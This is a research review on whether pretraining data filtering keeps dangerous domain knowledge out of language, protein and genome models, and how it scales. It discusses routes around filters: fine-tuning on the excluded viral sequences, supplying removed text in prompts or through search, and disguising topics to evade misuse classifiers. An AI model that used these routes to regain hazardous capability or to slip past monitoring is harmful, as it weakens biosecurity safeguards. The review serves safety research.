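Here $C$ is training compute, measured in multiples of the smallest run. Both models improve with compute, but the filtered one improves more slowly. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its loss on the target domain falls to 2.00.

| Compute | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Compute slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
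| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1 |
| 32 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 6 |
| 1,024 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 32 |
| 32,768 | 1.41 | 2.38 | 181 |
| 1,048,576 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1,024 |

The filtered model becomes dangerous in the last row, even though the slowdown grows in every row and a researcher who plotted it would conclude that filtering becomes more effective with scale. The filtered model needs 1,024 times as much compute to reach that point as it would without the filter. If the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, as in the estimates that Kim and colleagues cite, the delay is five years, though better training methods would shorten it. At the same growth rate, the delay from a 30-fold slowdown would last about two and a half years.

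Rathi and Radford's filtered models followed this pattern. Their medical loss kept falling with compute, but more slowly than that of the unfiltered models. To match an unfiltered model with 1.8 billion parameters, a document-filtered model would need at least 30 times the compute, or about 10 billion parameters. A token-filtered model would need at least 150 billion parameters. These are minimums because the slowdown grows with size, but developers already train models larger than both. An unfiltered model with 1.8 billion parameters knows too little medicine to be worrying, so a realistic danger threshold would take more compute to reach.

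A filtered model's loss could also level off above the threshold. This is more likely when the removed facts can't be inferred from the rest of the corpus, as with the founding date of a beekeepers' association. If the model can work them out from the science that remains, its loss should keep falling. Over a thirtyfold range of model sizes, it can be hard to tell whether a curve will eventually level off.

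The choice of measure also affects whether the gap appears to grow. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medicine from the training text of models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They removed whole documents, starting with the most medical, until they had discarded 20% of the tokens, and measured the models' loss on the correct answers to medical questions. Filtering raised this loss by 1.39 in the smallest model and 1.27 in the largest, with no clear trend in between. Token filtering raised it by 2.39 in the smallest model and 3.04 in the largest, but the largest model had a stricter filter than the others.

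The compute slowdown can grow even when the difference in loss stays constant, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. On the unfiltered curve above, getting from a loss of 3.0 to 2.5 takes about 6 times as much compute, while getting from 2.0 to 1.5 takes about 18 times as much, so the same gap of 0.5 is a slowdown of about 6 times for a weak model and 18 times for a strong one. "Filtering gets more effective with scale" is a fair summary of the compute figures, but the document-filtering results of Glarou and Jaggi would support only "filtering stays about as effective."

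### What loss and test scores leave out

Loss is convenient because it changes smoothly and picks up differences even between very small models. But it is an average over every token, and a few decisive facts barely affect it. Suppose a beekeeping article has 1,000 tokens, of which five carry the practical facts that a beginner needs. If a model's probability for each of those five rises from 10% to 90%, its average loss on the article falls by only

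$$\frac{5 \times \ln 9}{1{,}000} \approx 0.011.$$

On the scaling curves in these studies, such a change would be nearly invisible.

Loss can also overstate a model's ignorance. In the example sentences Roland and colleagues chose, filtering raised the loss mainly on specialized terms. A model that was never trained on the technical name for bees' alarm scent will predict beekeeping articles badly, but it might still advise a beginner, in everyday words, to use smoke.

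Multiple-choice questions come closer to testing knowledge than loss does, but they don't work well on small models. Rathi and Radford found that their unfiltered models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for the medical exams to show whether filtering had any effect. Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on correct answers for the same reason. So exam scores can't yet confirm the trend that loss suggests.

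A model that scores at chance may also have learned some of the answers. On 1,076 four-option questions, a score from random guessing can vary by about 2.6 percentage points either way. A model that had learned 37 of the answers and guessed the rest would typically score within that margin. Those 37 answers may be harmless if they are scattered across topics, but less so if they all concern one procedure.

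Scores can also rise without any gain in knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues added false biology documents to the training text, hoping to confuse the filtered models further, but the models often scored higher afterwards. The researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions.

WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of individual facts, while a dangerous project would require a user to combine many facts and act on them. Because small gains at each step multiply, a steady improvement in loss or exam scores could lead to a fairly sudden improvement at the whole task. A better proxy test would measure how well filtered models of several sizes complete long, harmless tasks in the removed subject, such as planning a year's work for an apiary if the filter removed beekeeping.

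### Could the trend reverse?

Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could show "U-shaped" scaling. As models grow, a filtered model's ability in the target domain would first fall relative to an unfiltered model's, then rise again once models could learn from the few samples the filter missed. They do not estimate the size at which the rise would begin, and they call for experiments above 7 billion parameters.

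The beekeeping example suggests why smaller experiments might miss a reversal. Suppose a fact appears 200 times in every 550 billion tokens, the amount of text that O'Brien and colleagues used, and a filter removes 98% of those statements. If larger corpora contain the same share of beekeeping text, compute-optimal models would see the fact this often:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Exposures without a filter | Exposures with the filter |
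|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 36 billion | 13 | 0.3 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 51 | 1 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 509 | 10 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5,091 | 102 |

In the first row, most filtered models would never see the fact. An experiment at that size can't show whether a model could learn from a handful of documents the filter missed, because there would be hardly any such documents for any one rare fact. At 700 billion parameters, a filtered model sees the fact more often than an unfiltered 7-billion-parameter model does, and it probably also learns more from each exposure.

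Medicine is a broader subject, and the document filter left a lot of medical text in the corpus. The gap kept widening anyway, which is some evidence against an early reversal. But average medical loss depends on thousands of facts and on general familiarity with medical language, so a model could begin to recover individual rare facts well before the average reflected it.

If the trend Gu and colleagues found holds at larger sizes, a fact as rare as the beekeeping fact is in the filtered corpus becomes worth storing at roughly 35 billion parameters. An informative series would therefore include several sizes on each side of that, from about 7 billion to a few hundred billion parameters, with a filtered and an unfiltered model at each size.

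An experiment that needs less compute could separate the effect of model size from that of exposure. Training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as training 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion. With the same filter, the fact would appear about 109 times in the smaller model's training data and about 10 times in the larger model's. If the larger model still learned more of the target domain, filters would have to become stricter as models grow, even if the number of missed documents stayed low.

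The controlled comparisons stop at 6.9 billion parameters, and evidence from larger models is harder to interpret. Casper and colleagues cite a finding by Wallace and colleagues that one filter was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models with up to 120 billion parameters. That could be an early sign that filtering starts to lose force in larger models, or the filter may have been weak. Casper and colleagues note that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed, which makes such results difficult to compare.

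Filtering could also become less effective because good filters become harder to build. Rathi and Radford trained their classifiers on labels from AI models far more capable than the ones they were filtering data for. A company training the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to do the labeling. This may matter little for a page obviously about beekeeping, since recognizing a subject is easier than mastering it. It matters more for text that would improve a very capable model's skill in the target domain without seeming to be about that domain.

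Even if the trend reversed, Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful. A filtered model would have to reason at length about a subject it had barely been trained on, and its written reasoning would give misuse classifiers more to detect. This benefit applies only to models that the developer runs, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without those classifiers.

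## What happens when protein and genome models are filtered?

When a filtered language model improves at the removed subject, it may have learned from documents the filter missed or inferred the knowledge from permitted ones. Models trained on biological sequences make these two explanations easier to separate. Public databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so a developer can remove a family of viruses almost exactly and leave related families in place. Any ability the model still has on the removed family must come mostly from the related ones.

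A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters, and a genome model learns to predict the next letter of DNA. To do this well, a model has to learn which changes evolution tolerates, so it can also estimate whether a mutation would damage a protein. For example, a model that has seen thousands of versions of an insect enzyme gives a low probability to a letter that never occurs at a certain position, and a mutation to that letter would probably do harm.

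Developers of open-weight biological models commonly rely on filtering as a safeguard. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe a genome model with up to 40 billion parameters. Its training data excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants) but included viruses that infect bacteria. Evo 2 predicted the excluded genomes badly, and its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements.

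The developers of the protein model ESM3 removed viral proteins, and proteins from a US government list of dangerous organisms and toxins, before training their open version. They also trained a matching model without the filter. The filter lowered the rank correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects from 0.28 to 0.17 for viral proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 for other proteins. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The model's accuracy in predicting the shapes of viral proteins fell much less, from 0.60 to 0.56 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

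### The same filters at five sizes

Those comparisons can't show how the effect of filtering changes with model size. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of an older protein model called ESM-2. They compared four filters, each of which removed everything that the narrower ones did:

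- The narrowest removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the training set.
- The next removed proteins from viruses that infect any eukaryote, 0.26%.
- A broader one removed all viral proteins, 0.88%.
- The broadest also removed close relatives of viral proteins found in other organisms, 4.8% in total.

Every model trained on about 315 billion tokens, whereas in Rathi and Radford's compute-optimal runs the larger models saw more data. The researchers measured the models' loss on hidden letters, compared their predicted mutation effects with laboratory results, and tested whether their internal activity revealed contacts. Contacts are pairs of amino acids that lie far apart in the chain but touch once the protein folds.

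The table shows how filtering changed performance on viral proteins. The first three columns of results compare models trained without any viral proteins to unfiltered models of the same size. The last column gives the further increase in loss when the filter also removed the relatives.

| Parameters | Increase in loss | Change in correlation for mutation effects | Change in precision for contacts | Further increase in loss without relatives |
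|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | No material drop | 0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | No material drop | 0.001 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.6 points | 0.012 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.7 points | 0.036 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.8 points | 0.086 |

The drop in mutation prediction is statistically clear only at the two largest model sizes. Filtering hardly changed performance on non-viral proteins. Loss on these proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any size, and the two largest filtered models were slightly better at finding contacts in them.

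The widening gap matches the trend in language models. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so chance may explain some of the differences between sizes. They also stopped at 150,000 training steps, while the original ESM-2 models were trained for 500,000. Since the gap grew throughout training at the two largest sizes, longer runs would probably have widened it further.

### The filtered models still improved

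From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196. The correlation of the model trained without viral proteins rose by 0.071, or 36% as much. The larger filtered model was therefore better on viral mutations than the smaller one, even though the filter had become more effective by the usual comparison with an unfiltered model of the same size.

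The two curves start at almost the same point, which allows a rough estimate of how long the filter delays a given level of ability. The increase in size was 375-fold, or $10^{2.57}$. If the filtered model kept gaining at the same rate for each tenfold increase, it would match the unfiltered 3-billion-parameter model at about

$$8 \text{ million} \times 10^{2.57/0.36} \approx 100 \text{ trillion parameters}.$$

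The estimate is very uncertain because the 36% has a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 60%. At 60%, the filtered model would catch up at about 160 billion parameters, not far above the 98 billion of the largest ESM3 model. At 13%, it would never catch up in practice.

Some of the improvement probably comes from principles that apply to all proteins. Laboratory measurements of mutations can record stability, or how well the protein holds its shape, or fitness, which is how well the protein or organism does its job. At the two largest model sizes, filtering reduced accuracy on viral fitness more than on viral stability. This may be because a model can learn something about stability from any protein, while what helps a particular virus depends more on that virus. With only six stability measurements for viral proteins in the main benchmark, this explanation is plausible but not established.

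### Learning from relatives

The last column of the table measures generalization more directly. Removing the non-viral relatives made almost no difference to the smallest models, but at 3 billion parameters it increased loss further, by about half as much as removing the viral proteins had. The larger models had therefore been learning about viral proteins from sequences that a filter based on the "virus" label would keep. Critics of filtering predict this effect, but a broader filter removed it with almost no damage to performance on other proteins.

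Some of those relatives may be more like documents that a filter missed than science it was meant to allow. Viruses can leave copies of their genes in their hosts' genomes, and databases may then list the resulting proteins under the host, so a filter that relies on those labels would miss them.

The models generalized much less between viral families. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model, its predictions got worse mainly for those families. Predictions for the remaining families were largely unaffected, apart from some families with too few test sequences for a reliable estimate. So the model needed data from a family to predict it well. This favors narrow filters, but it also means removing one family offers little protection against misuse of another.

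The filter also affected virus families unevenly, which the averages don't show. Among families with enough test sequences to compare, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 78% of the increase in loss at 3 billion parameters. Retroviruses make up only about 3% of the viral proteins the filter removed but 18% of the viral test set, because the researchers sampled a set number of proteins from each group of viruses. A test set with the same mixture as the removed data would have shown a smaller average effect.

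Filtering also affected mutation prediction unevenly. The correlation fell by an average of 0.342 on the six sets of viral measurements that concerned retroviruses, and by an average of about 0.07 on the other 25. Retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had made predictions worse.

The likely reason is that the unfiltered model predicted retroviruses much better than any other family. Both models were poor at most other families, so the filter had little ability to remove there, and its small effect doesn't show that the filtered model inferred what it had missed. A better learner might get more out of the same sequences, which would give the filter more to prevent.

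### Catching up after training

Maiwald and colleagues also trained the filtered models further on the removed proteins. They expected the larger models to need fewer tokens to catch up, since larger models usually learn more from each example. The larger models did improve faster per training step, but filtering had left them so much further behind that they needed more tokens. Even so, the computing time for the largest model to catch up cost under 80 dollars, not counting the work of finding and preparing the data.

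The increase in tokens is clearest up to 650 million parameters. From there to 3 billion, the compute needed to restore the loss rose three- to sixfold, but the larger model uses about four times as much compute per token, so the number of tokens may have risen or fallen. The researchers tested the largest model's loss too rarely to tell which. On mutation prediction, the number of tokens seems to have risen.

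A different target could reverse the result. Each filtered model had to match an unfiltered model of its own size, so the larger ones had a higher standard to reach. Larger filtered models started with a lower loss on viral proteins and, at least up to 650 million parameters, reduced it faster, so they would have needed fewer tokens to reach any fixed loss. If a fixed level of ability is dangerous, greater sample efficiency does make relearning easier, even though catching up with an unfiltered model of the same size takes longer.

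Training on data that the filter allows also restored part of the ability. The researchers took the 3-billion-parameter model pretrained without viral proteins and their relatives, and trained it further on measured mutation effects in non-viral proteins. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.14 to 0.21, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral measurements, the same training closed 33% of the gap. An unfiltered model given this training also improved and stayed ahead.

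### What remained inside Evo 2

Two studies of Evo 2 concluded that its filter was fragile. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applied it to the 7-billion-parameter version. The tests used a probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal activity, to look for information that the model's ordinary predictions didn't reveal. Evo 2's probabilities had a correlation of only 0.034 with measured mutation effects in human viruses. The probe reached 0.15 to 0.16, about the same as an ESM-2 model trained on viral proteins.

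Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that Evo 2 had already acquired the excluded knowledge, but the probe could also have learned something from the several thousand measured viral mutations they fitted it to. They ran the same test on Llama, a language model that had not been trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 did about 53% better, which implies a score of roughly 0.10 for Llama. About two-thirds of the probe's success therefore didn't require a genome model. Evo 2 had a larger lead, 77%, in predicting the severity of the disease that different strains of one virus cause in mice, so its training on permitted genomes did contribute something.

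Further training quickly restored some excluded knowledge. When trained on other species in the same genus, the closest grouping above species, Evo 2 soon predicted the genomes of a species it had not seen about as well as it predicted permitted sequences. Training on other genera in the same family helped much less. It cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 20% in one family and had no significant effect in another. This agrees with the limited transfer between families in the protein models.

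Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained one version of Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans and another, as a control, on viruses that infect bacteria. On 12 human viruses held back from training, the human-virus version predicted slightly better than the control, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also tested whether the models could recognize mutations that help a virus escape the immune system, using a virus that none of the versions had seen. The original model and the control did no better than guessing, which scores 0.5. The human-virus version scored 0.59, compared with 0.8 for a specialized tool.

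### Do the studies conflict?

Most of the apparent conflict arises because the studies make different comparisons. Maiwald and colleagues compare a filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one, which shows how much ability the filter prevented. The Evo 2 studies have no such unfiltered model, so they show how much ability someone can get out of a filtered model. Both sets of results can be true, because filtering can greatly reduce a model's ability without eliminating it.

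A probe of an unfiltered Evo 2 might have scored much higher, so matching ESM-2 doesn't show that the filter had no effect. ESM-2 takes proteins as input instead of DNA, was trained on different data, and does relatively badly on viral proteins. The contact test on the protein models also used internal activity, and the filtered models scored lower on it than their unfiltered twins. The test's formula was fitted only to non-viral proteins, so the fitting added no information about viral ones.

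All three studies nevertheless agree that someone who has the excluded sequences can restore at least some of the lost ability with further training. Wei and colleagues claim only that filtering is risky as the sole defense, not that it is completely ineffective. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a plain-language summary by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, adds that Evo 2's correlation of around 0.2 on mutation effects is far too low for reliable misuse.

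### What carries over to language models

The filtered protein models improved with size even though their training data contained almost none of the target material. So if a language model improves on a subject that was filtered out, that does not necessarily mean the filter missed relevant material.

The weak transfer between virus families is less likely to hold for language models. A language model can learn general principles from a chemistry textbook and apply them step by step in writing, whereas a protein model gets only sequences and has to find any common principles itself. Language models may therefore infer more of what a filter removed. They can also use documents that a user supplies. Some newer protein models look up related proteins when making a prediction, which might weaken a filter in a similar way, but Maiwald and colleagues did not test such models.

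Biological models may also be unusually easy to retrain on the excluded sequences, because most of them are in public databases. For a language model, someone might first have to find, select and clean the relevant text.

Because the filtering was nearly exact, these experiments can't show how much a model gains from a few missed documents. Protein databases would be good for studying this because researchers would know almost exactly how many examples each model had seen, unlike with web text. They could remove a harmless family of plant enzymes, put back 10, 100 or 1,000 of its sequences, and train models of several sizes on each version.

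## How much must a filtered model be shown to catch up?

Filtering limits what a model learns in pretraining, but anyone who has the weights can continue training it on documents about the missing subject. Researchers can measure how much data or compute the filtered model then needs to match an unfiltered one on that subject. This amount shows how long the filter's protection would last and how sample-efficient the model is. For example, they could train a model that knows biology but not beekeeping on beekeeping documents and count how much text it needs. If a few pages were enough, the few pages that a filter misses might also be enough to teach the model the subject during pretraining.

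### Faster learning against a wider gap

As with the protein models, larger language models may learn faster from each example but start further behind their unfiltered counterparts. If a model is behind by a gap $G$ and closes $r$ of it with every million tokens, the cost in millions of tokens is roughly

$$n = \frac{G}{r}.$$

The cost rises with model size only if the gap grows faster than the speed of learning. The choice of target matters as well, as these invented scores on a beekeeping exam show:

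| Model | Filtered score | Unfiltered score | Points gained per million tokens | Tokens to match the unfiltered model | Tokens to score 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 40 | 2 | 5 million | 5 million |
| Large | 32 | 62 | 4 | 7.5 million | 2 million |

The large filtered model needs 50% more text than the small one to catch up with an unfiltered model of its own size, but 60% less to reach a score of 40. The studies of language models only measure catch-up against an unfiltered model of the same size, so they may make large models look safer than they are.

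### How the cost changes with size

Glarou and Jaggi measured how much further training their filtered medical models needed to catch up. They trained each one on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, until it predicted other PubMed articles as well as the unfiltered model did. Pretraining was compute-optimal, so the larger models had also been pretrained on more text.

| Parameters | Tokens needed after document filtering | Per million pretraining tokens | Tokens needed after token filtering | Per million pretraining tokens |
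|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 58 | 0.16 million | 71 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 27 | 0.18 million | 40 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 12 | 0.18 million | 17 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 5 | 0.23 million | 11 |

After document filtering, larger models needed slightly less data to catch up, because their faster learning just outweighed the wider gap they had to close. The amount fell from about three updates to about two and a half, at 40,960 tokens per update. After token filtering, the wider gap mattered more, so larger models needed more data. However, most of that increase came at the largest size, where Glarou and Jaggi also used a stricter filter. With the same filter throughout, the amount rose only from 0.16 to 0.18 million tokens.

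Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean faster learning, because the larger models were also pretrained on more text. Their largest model had about 30 times as many parameters as their smallest and read about 30 times as much text, so the share would have fallen thirtyfold even if every model had needed the same number of tokens to catch up. In the table above, the token-filtered models' share fell by more than a factor of six even though the number of tokens they needed rose. Measuring catch-up as a share of pretraining may also explain part of the disagreement with Maiwald and colleagues, who gave protein models of every size the same amount of pretraining and found that the share grew with size.

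The two medical studies also disagree about how much token filtering helps. In Rathi and Radford's 1.8-billion-parameter models, replacing medical tokens with a blank made relearning take nearly nine times as many tokens as document filtering did. Glarou and Jaggi found that it took about twice as many at 1.03 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter was probably harder to improve on, since they set it to catch 99% of medical documents, while Rathi and Radford chose a threshold that balanced recall against precision.

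### Matching the loss is easier than learning the subject

A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, which is too little to teach a model medicine. In Glarou and Jaggi's results, the document-filtered models had not improved at medical questions when they first matched the unfiltered ones on PubMed articles. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model's loss on the correct answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before the extra training and 1.54 above it afterwards.

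The models had probably learned how research articles are written. The unfiltered model had learned medicine from educational web pages, so it also had little practice with that style, and a filtered model could make up for missing knowledge by becoming more familiar with it.

Judging by its measured precision and recall, the filter left roughly 20 million tokens of medical text in the largest model's pretraining data, about 200 times the 100,000 tokens that the model later needed to catch up on PubMed. If 100,000 tokens were enough to restore medical knowledge, the documents that the filter missed should have done so already. Text scattered through pretraining teaches a model less than the same text shown all at once at the end, but a change of genre is a simpler explanation for most of the difference.

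The smallest amounts of data reported for relearning are therefore poor evidence that a few missed documents can undo a filter. They show that a target average loss is easy to reach.

### Why one study needed thousands of times more text

O'Brien and colleagues got a very different result with 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained them further on 305 million tokens of scientific papers from the filtered subject, in 10,000 updates. O'Brien reports in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the filtered models improved but were still well below the unfiltered one. Catching up fully would therefore take more than 305 million tokens, at least 3,000 times as many as Glarou and Jaggi's largest document-filtered model took. As a share of pretraining, the amount was still over 100 times as high.

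Most of the difference probably comes from what was measured. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about particular facts, and a model can't answer those by getting used to the style of research papers. The extra training included the papers the questions were written from, which should have helped, but each paper appeared only twice. The exposure curves for invented facts suggest that a model learns few of the facts on a page from two exposures, so this result fits those experiments better than the PubMed figures do.

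How much data a filtered model needs to catch up also depends on the unfiltered model it has to match. A compute-optimal model with 1 billion parameters learns little medicine, so matching it takes little data. The unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model was trained on 550 billion tokens, about 27 times as many as Glarou and Jaggi's largest, but it was still a modest standard. It scored 43% on the stricter multiple-choice questions, compared with 35% for the model with the strongest filter. With the options hidden, the scores were 36% and 24%. Two passes of training on thousands of relevant papers did not close even these gaps.

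The breadth of the filter has less predictable effects. A broader filter removes more of the background that makes new facts easy to learn, so it should increase the number of tokens needed to catch up. But a broad subject like medicine also overlaps with ordinary English and general biology, which a filtered model has already learned, so average loss recovers sooner. The training algorithm also matters. When Glarou and Jaggi used a different one for both pretraining and the later training, their smallest document-filtered model needed 0.27 million tokens instead of 0.13 million.

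Training a model further on unrelated text can show whether it is relearning a subject or regaining access to knowledge it already has. When O'Brien and colleagues did this with Wikipedia text, the knowledge quickly came back in models whose developers had suppressed it after pretraining, so it must still have been in the weights. The filtered models did not improve. The amount of training needed to relearn a subject is therefore a measure of learning speed only for filtered models.

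Compute is a minor expense for a determined person, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a few thousand more updates would add little to it. They expect the obstacle to be getting good documents. The question set and its companion datasets, which cover subjects chosen to be fairly harmless, reportedly cost over 200,000 dollars to create. Greater sample efficiency would weaken this obstacle. If a model learned as much from 1,000 papers as current models do from 24,000, someone would need far less expert help to assemble them.

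### Training against the removed documents

A developer who filters a corpus usually throws the removed documents away. Glarou and Jaggi put them to use in a method they call DETER, which suppresses the subject during pretraining:

1. The developer filters the corpus as usual and sets aside the documents that are most clearly about the target domain. In the medical experiments, these made up 5% of the original tokens.
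2. The model pretrains on the filtered corpus.
3. After every 50 ordinary updates, the training software shows the model some of the documents set aside and shifts the parameters in the direction that makes its predictions of them worse.
4. Ordinary training then resumes and repairs most of the damage to other subjects.

The table compares the relearning cost with that of document filtering alone.

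| Parameters | Tokens needed after suppression | Multiple of document filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 2.09 million | 20 |

Here the amount of training needed to relearn medicine clearly rises with model size, even though the researchers used a gentler setting for the largest model. Timing seems essential. When they applied the same kind of reversed update to a finished 521-million-parameter model, using the same documents, the training needed to relearn rose by only 6%. It is unknown why suppression works so much better during pretraining. The model may end up with less medical knowledge, or it may organize that knowledge in a way that makes more medicine harder to learn.

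Suppression adds about 2% to pretraining compute and uses roughly 33 to 50% more memory, because it needs separate running records for the two kinds of update. Sharing one set of records made suppression look stronger at the end of pretraining, but nearly all the extra effect vanished within the first few updates of later training. Sharing also did far more damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

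Even with separate records, suppression did some damage to answers on biology questions. At 113 million parameters, it roughly doubled the harm that filtering had already done. At 1.03 billion, it increased that harm by only about a third, and token filtering did more harm than suppression. Performance on general text fell very little at any size.

The 20-fold figure overstates how much more ignorant of medicine the model became. At 521 million parameters, suppression raised the loss on PubMed articles by about 11, which left the model worse at predicting medical text than if it guessed tokens at random. Some of the later training therefore goes into undoing this effect before the model learns any medicine. Even so, when the suppressed model matched the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed, it was further behind on medical questions than the document-filtered model was when it reached the same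 loss. In longer runs, however, token-filtered models ended up about as bad at medical questions as suppressed ones, and the gap between them closed sooner at the larger model size.

The 2.09 million tokens are only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining. The experiments also stop at about 1 billion parameters, cover one proxy domain and use one pretraining run per model. But they do show that the amount of data a filtered model needs to catch up doesn't have to fall as models learn faster, since developers can change how a model is trained as well as what it reads.

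Suppression could also offset some of what a model learns from documents the filter missed, but only if it affects more than the documents used for it. Its effects did extend to PubMed articles, which came from outside the training corpus. But a beekeeping thread in everyday language might be too different from the articles the filter caught for suppression to offset what the model learns from it. And if the filter removes a harmless page by mistake, the developer may end up training the model against that page.

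### Putting the text in the prompt

A user may be able to get a filtered model's help without changing its weights. In O'Brien and colleagues' test with scientific abstracts, the filtered models performed nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt included the abstract. The researchers had asked for questions that non-experts would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it.

In-context learning of this kind is very sample-efficient. A fact that a model would need hundreds of exposures to learn in its weights has to appear only once in the prompt. The fact doesn't carry over to the next conversation, but the user can paste it in again. Glarou and Jaggi's largest document-filtered model needed 100,000 tokens to catch up on PubMed. Many current models accept prompts longer than that, so a beekeeping manual would fit in one.

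Finding an answer in an abstract is easy. Harder tasks, such as planning a year's work for an apiary from a manual, require a model to connect distant passages, notice when two conflict, and fill in steps the writer thought too obvious to mention. Unfamiliar vocabulary would slow down a filtered model, but a model that reads better can learn the terms from the text itself.

With search tools, a model can find the manual itself, so the user doesn't have to. A model that has never read about bees can search for "why did half my bees fly away", learn from the results that beekeepers call this swarming, and search again with that word. After a few searches, it may be reading the same pages that the filter removed from its training data. As models get better at searching and reading, a filter's protection depends increasingly on what they can find rather than what their weights contain.

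O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little when a search tool can find the text, because the user could find it without the model. This is a fair reason to worry less, and it holds for a single fact with a clear name. It is weaker when the answer has to be assembled from 50 technical papers, because most people couldn't read them all, let alone combine them.

Other safeguards can partly make up for this weakness. Circuit breaking, which is applied after pretraining, scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Models that had undergone both filtering and circuit breaking failed the questions even when given text containing the answer. But none of the combinations that O'Brien and colleagues tried worked against someone who could both train the model further and supply the text.

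A developer that keeps its weights private can benefit from how easily a filtered model catches up. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the model to a database of sensitive material only for trusted users. Rathi and Radford similarly propose two versions of a model, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for approved users. The developer could make the complete version by training the filtered one on the missing text instead of starting again, which is easier if the model relearns quickly.

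### A model that has to look things up

Rathi and Radford's point about monitoring also applies to search tools. A filtered model that has to search, read and reason in writing gives a safety classifier more to examine than a model that answers from memory.

The advantage can be large even if the classifier is weak. Suppose it recognizes a harmful passage only 10% of the time. It would catch a one-passage answer 10% of the time. If the model instead produces 20 passages of searching and reasoning, and the classifier's successes are independent, the chance of catching at least one is

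$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

In practice the successes would not be independent, since a user who disguises beekeeping as a question about wasps disguises it in every passage. False alarms also add up. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless passages would interrupt nearly 10% of harmless 20-passage conversations, so a developer might have to make the classifier less sensitive.

The developer can also inspect the pages that a search tool returns before they reach the model. A model reads perhaps dozens of pages for one answer, compared with hundreds of millions in a pretraining corpus, so the developer can use a much better classifier on each. Inspecting search results doesn't catch text that the user pastes in, but the developer can scan that too.

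Safeguards of this kind would be harder to build if a model couldn't recognize a subject it had never learned. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model pretrained with medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. Rathi and Radford suspect it had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It was poor at finer distinctions, such as between neurology and infectious disease. The model pretrained with whole medical documents removed did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

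Monitoring also depends on models writing down their reasoning. Recent models can combine two or three facts without writing out the steps, and a model that needs fewer written steps leaves less text for a classifier to check. Lookups are easier to detect because the search request has to leave the model. Neither kind of monitoring helps once the weights are public.

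## Why do AI developers report conflicting results?

In August 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which filtering lowered a model's scores on weapons-related questions with little harm to its other abilities. The same month, OpenAI reported that cutting the biology in the training data of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, had no substantial effect. Early in 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, wrote on X that the company had looked into filtering out chemical and biological weapons data and decided against it. These reports conflict less than they seem to, because the companies removed different amounts of text and judged the results by different standards.

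### What the two companies measured

Chen and colleagues trained models in pairs, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so that both models saw the same number of documents. They then tested both on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the collection that includes WMDP-Bio. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. Measured from that baseline, the filter removed a third of the score:

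$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 33\%$$

General knowledge, chemistry and biology, code and prose showed no significant drop, though results on mathematics were noisy.

The 33% reduction is from a low baseline. The scores imply that the model had learned about 12% of the answers without the filter and 8% with it, assuming that it guessed the rest. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized, and the 33% comes from one of several filter thresholds that they tried.

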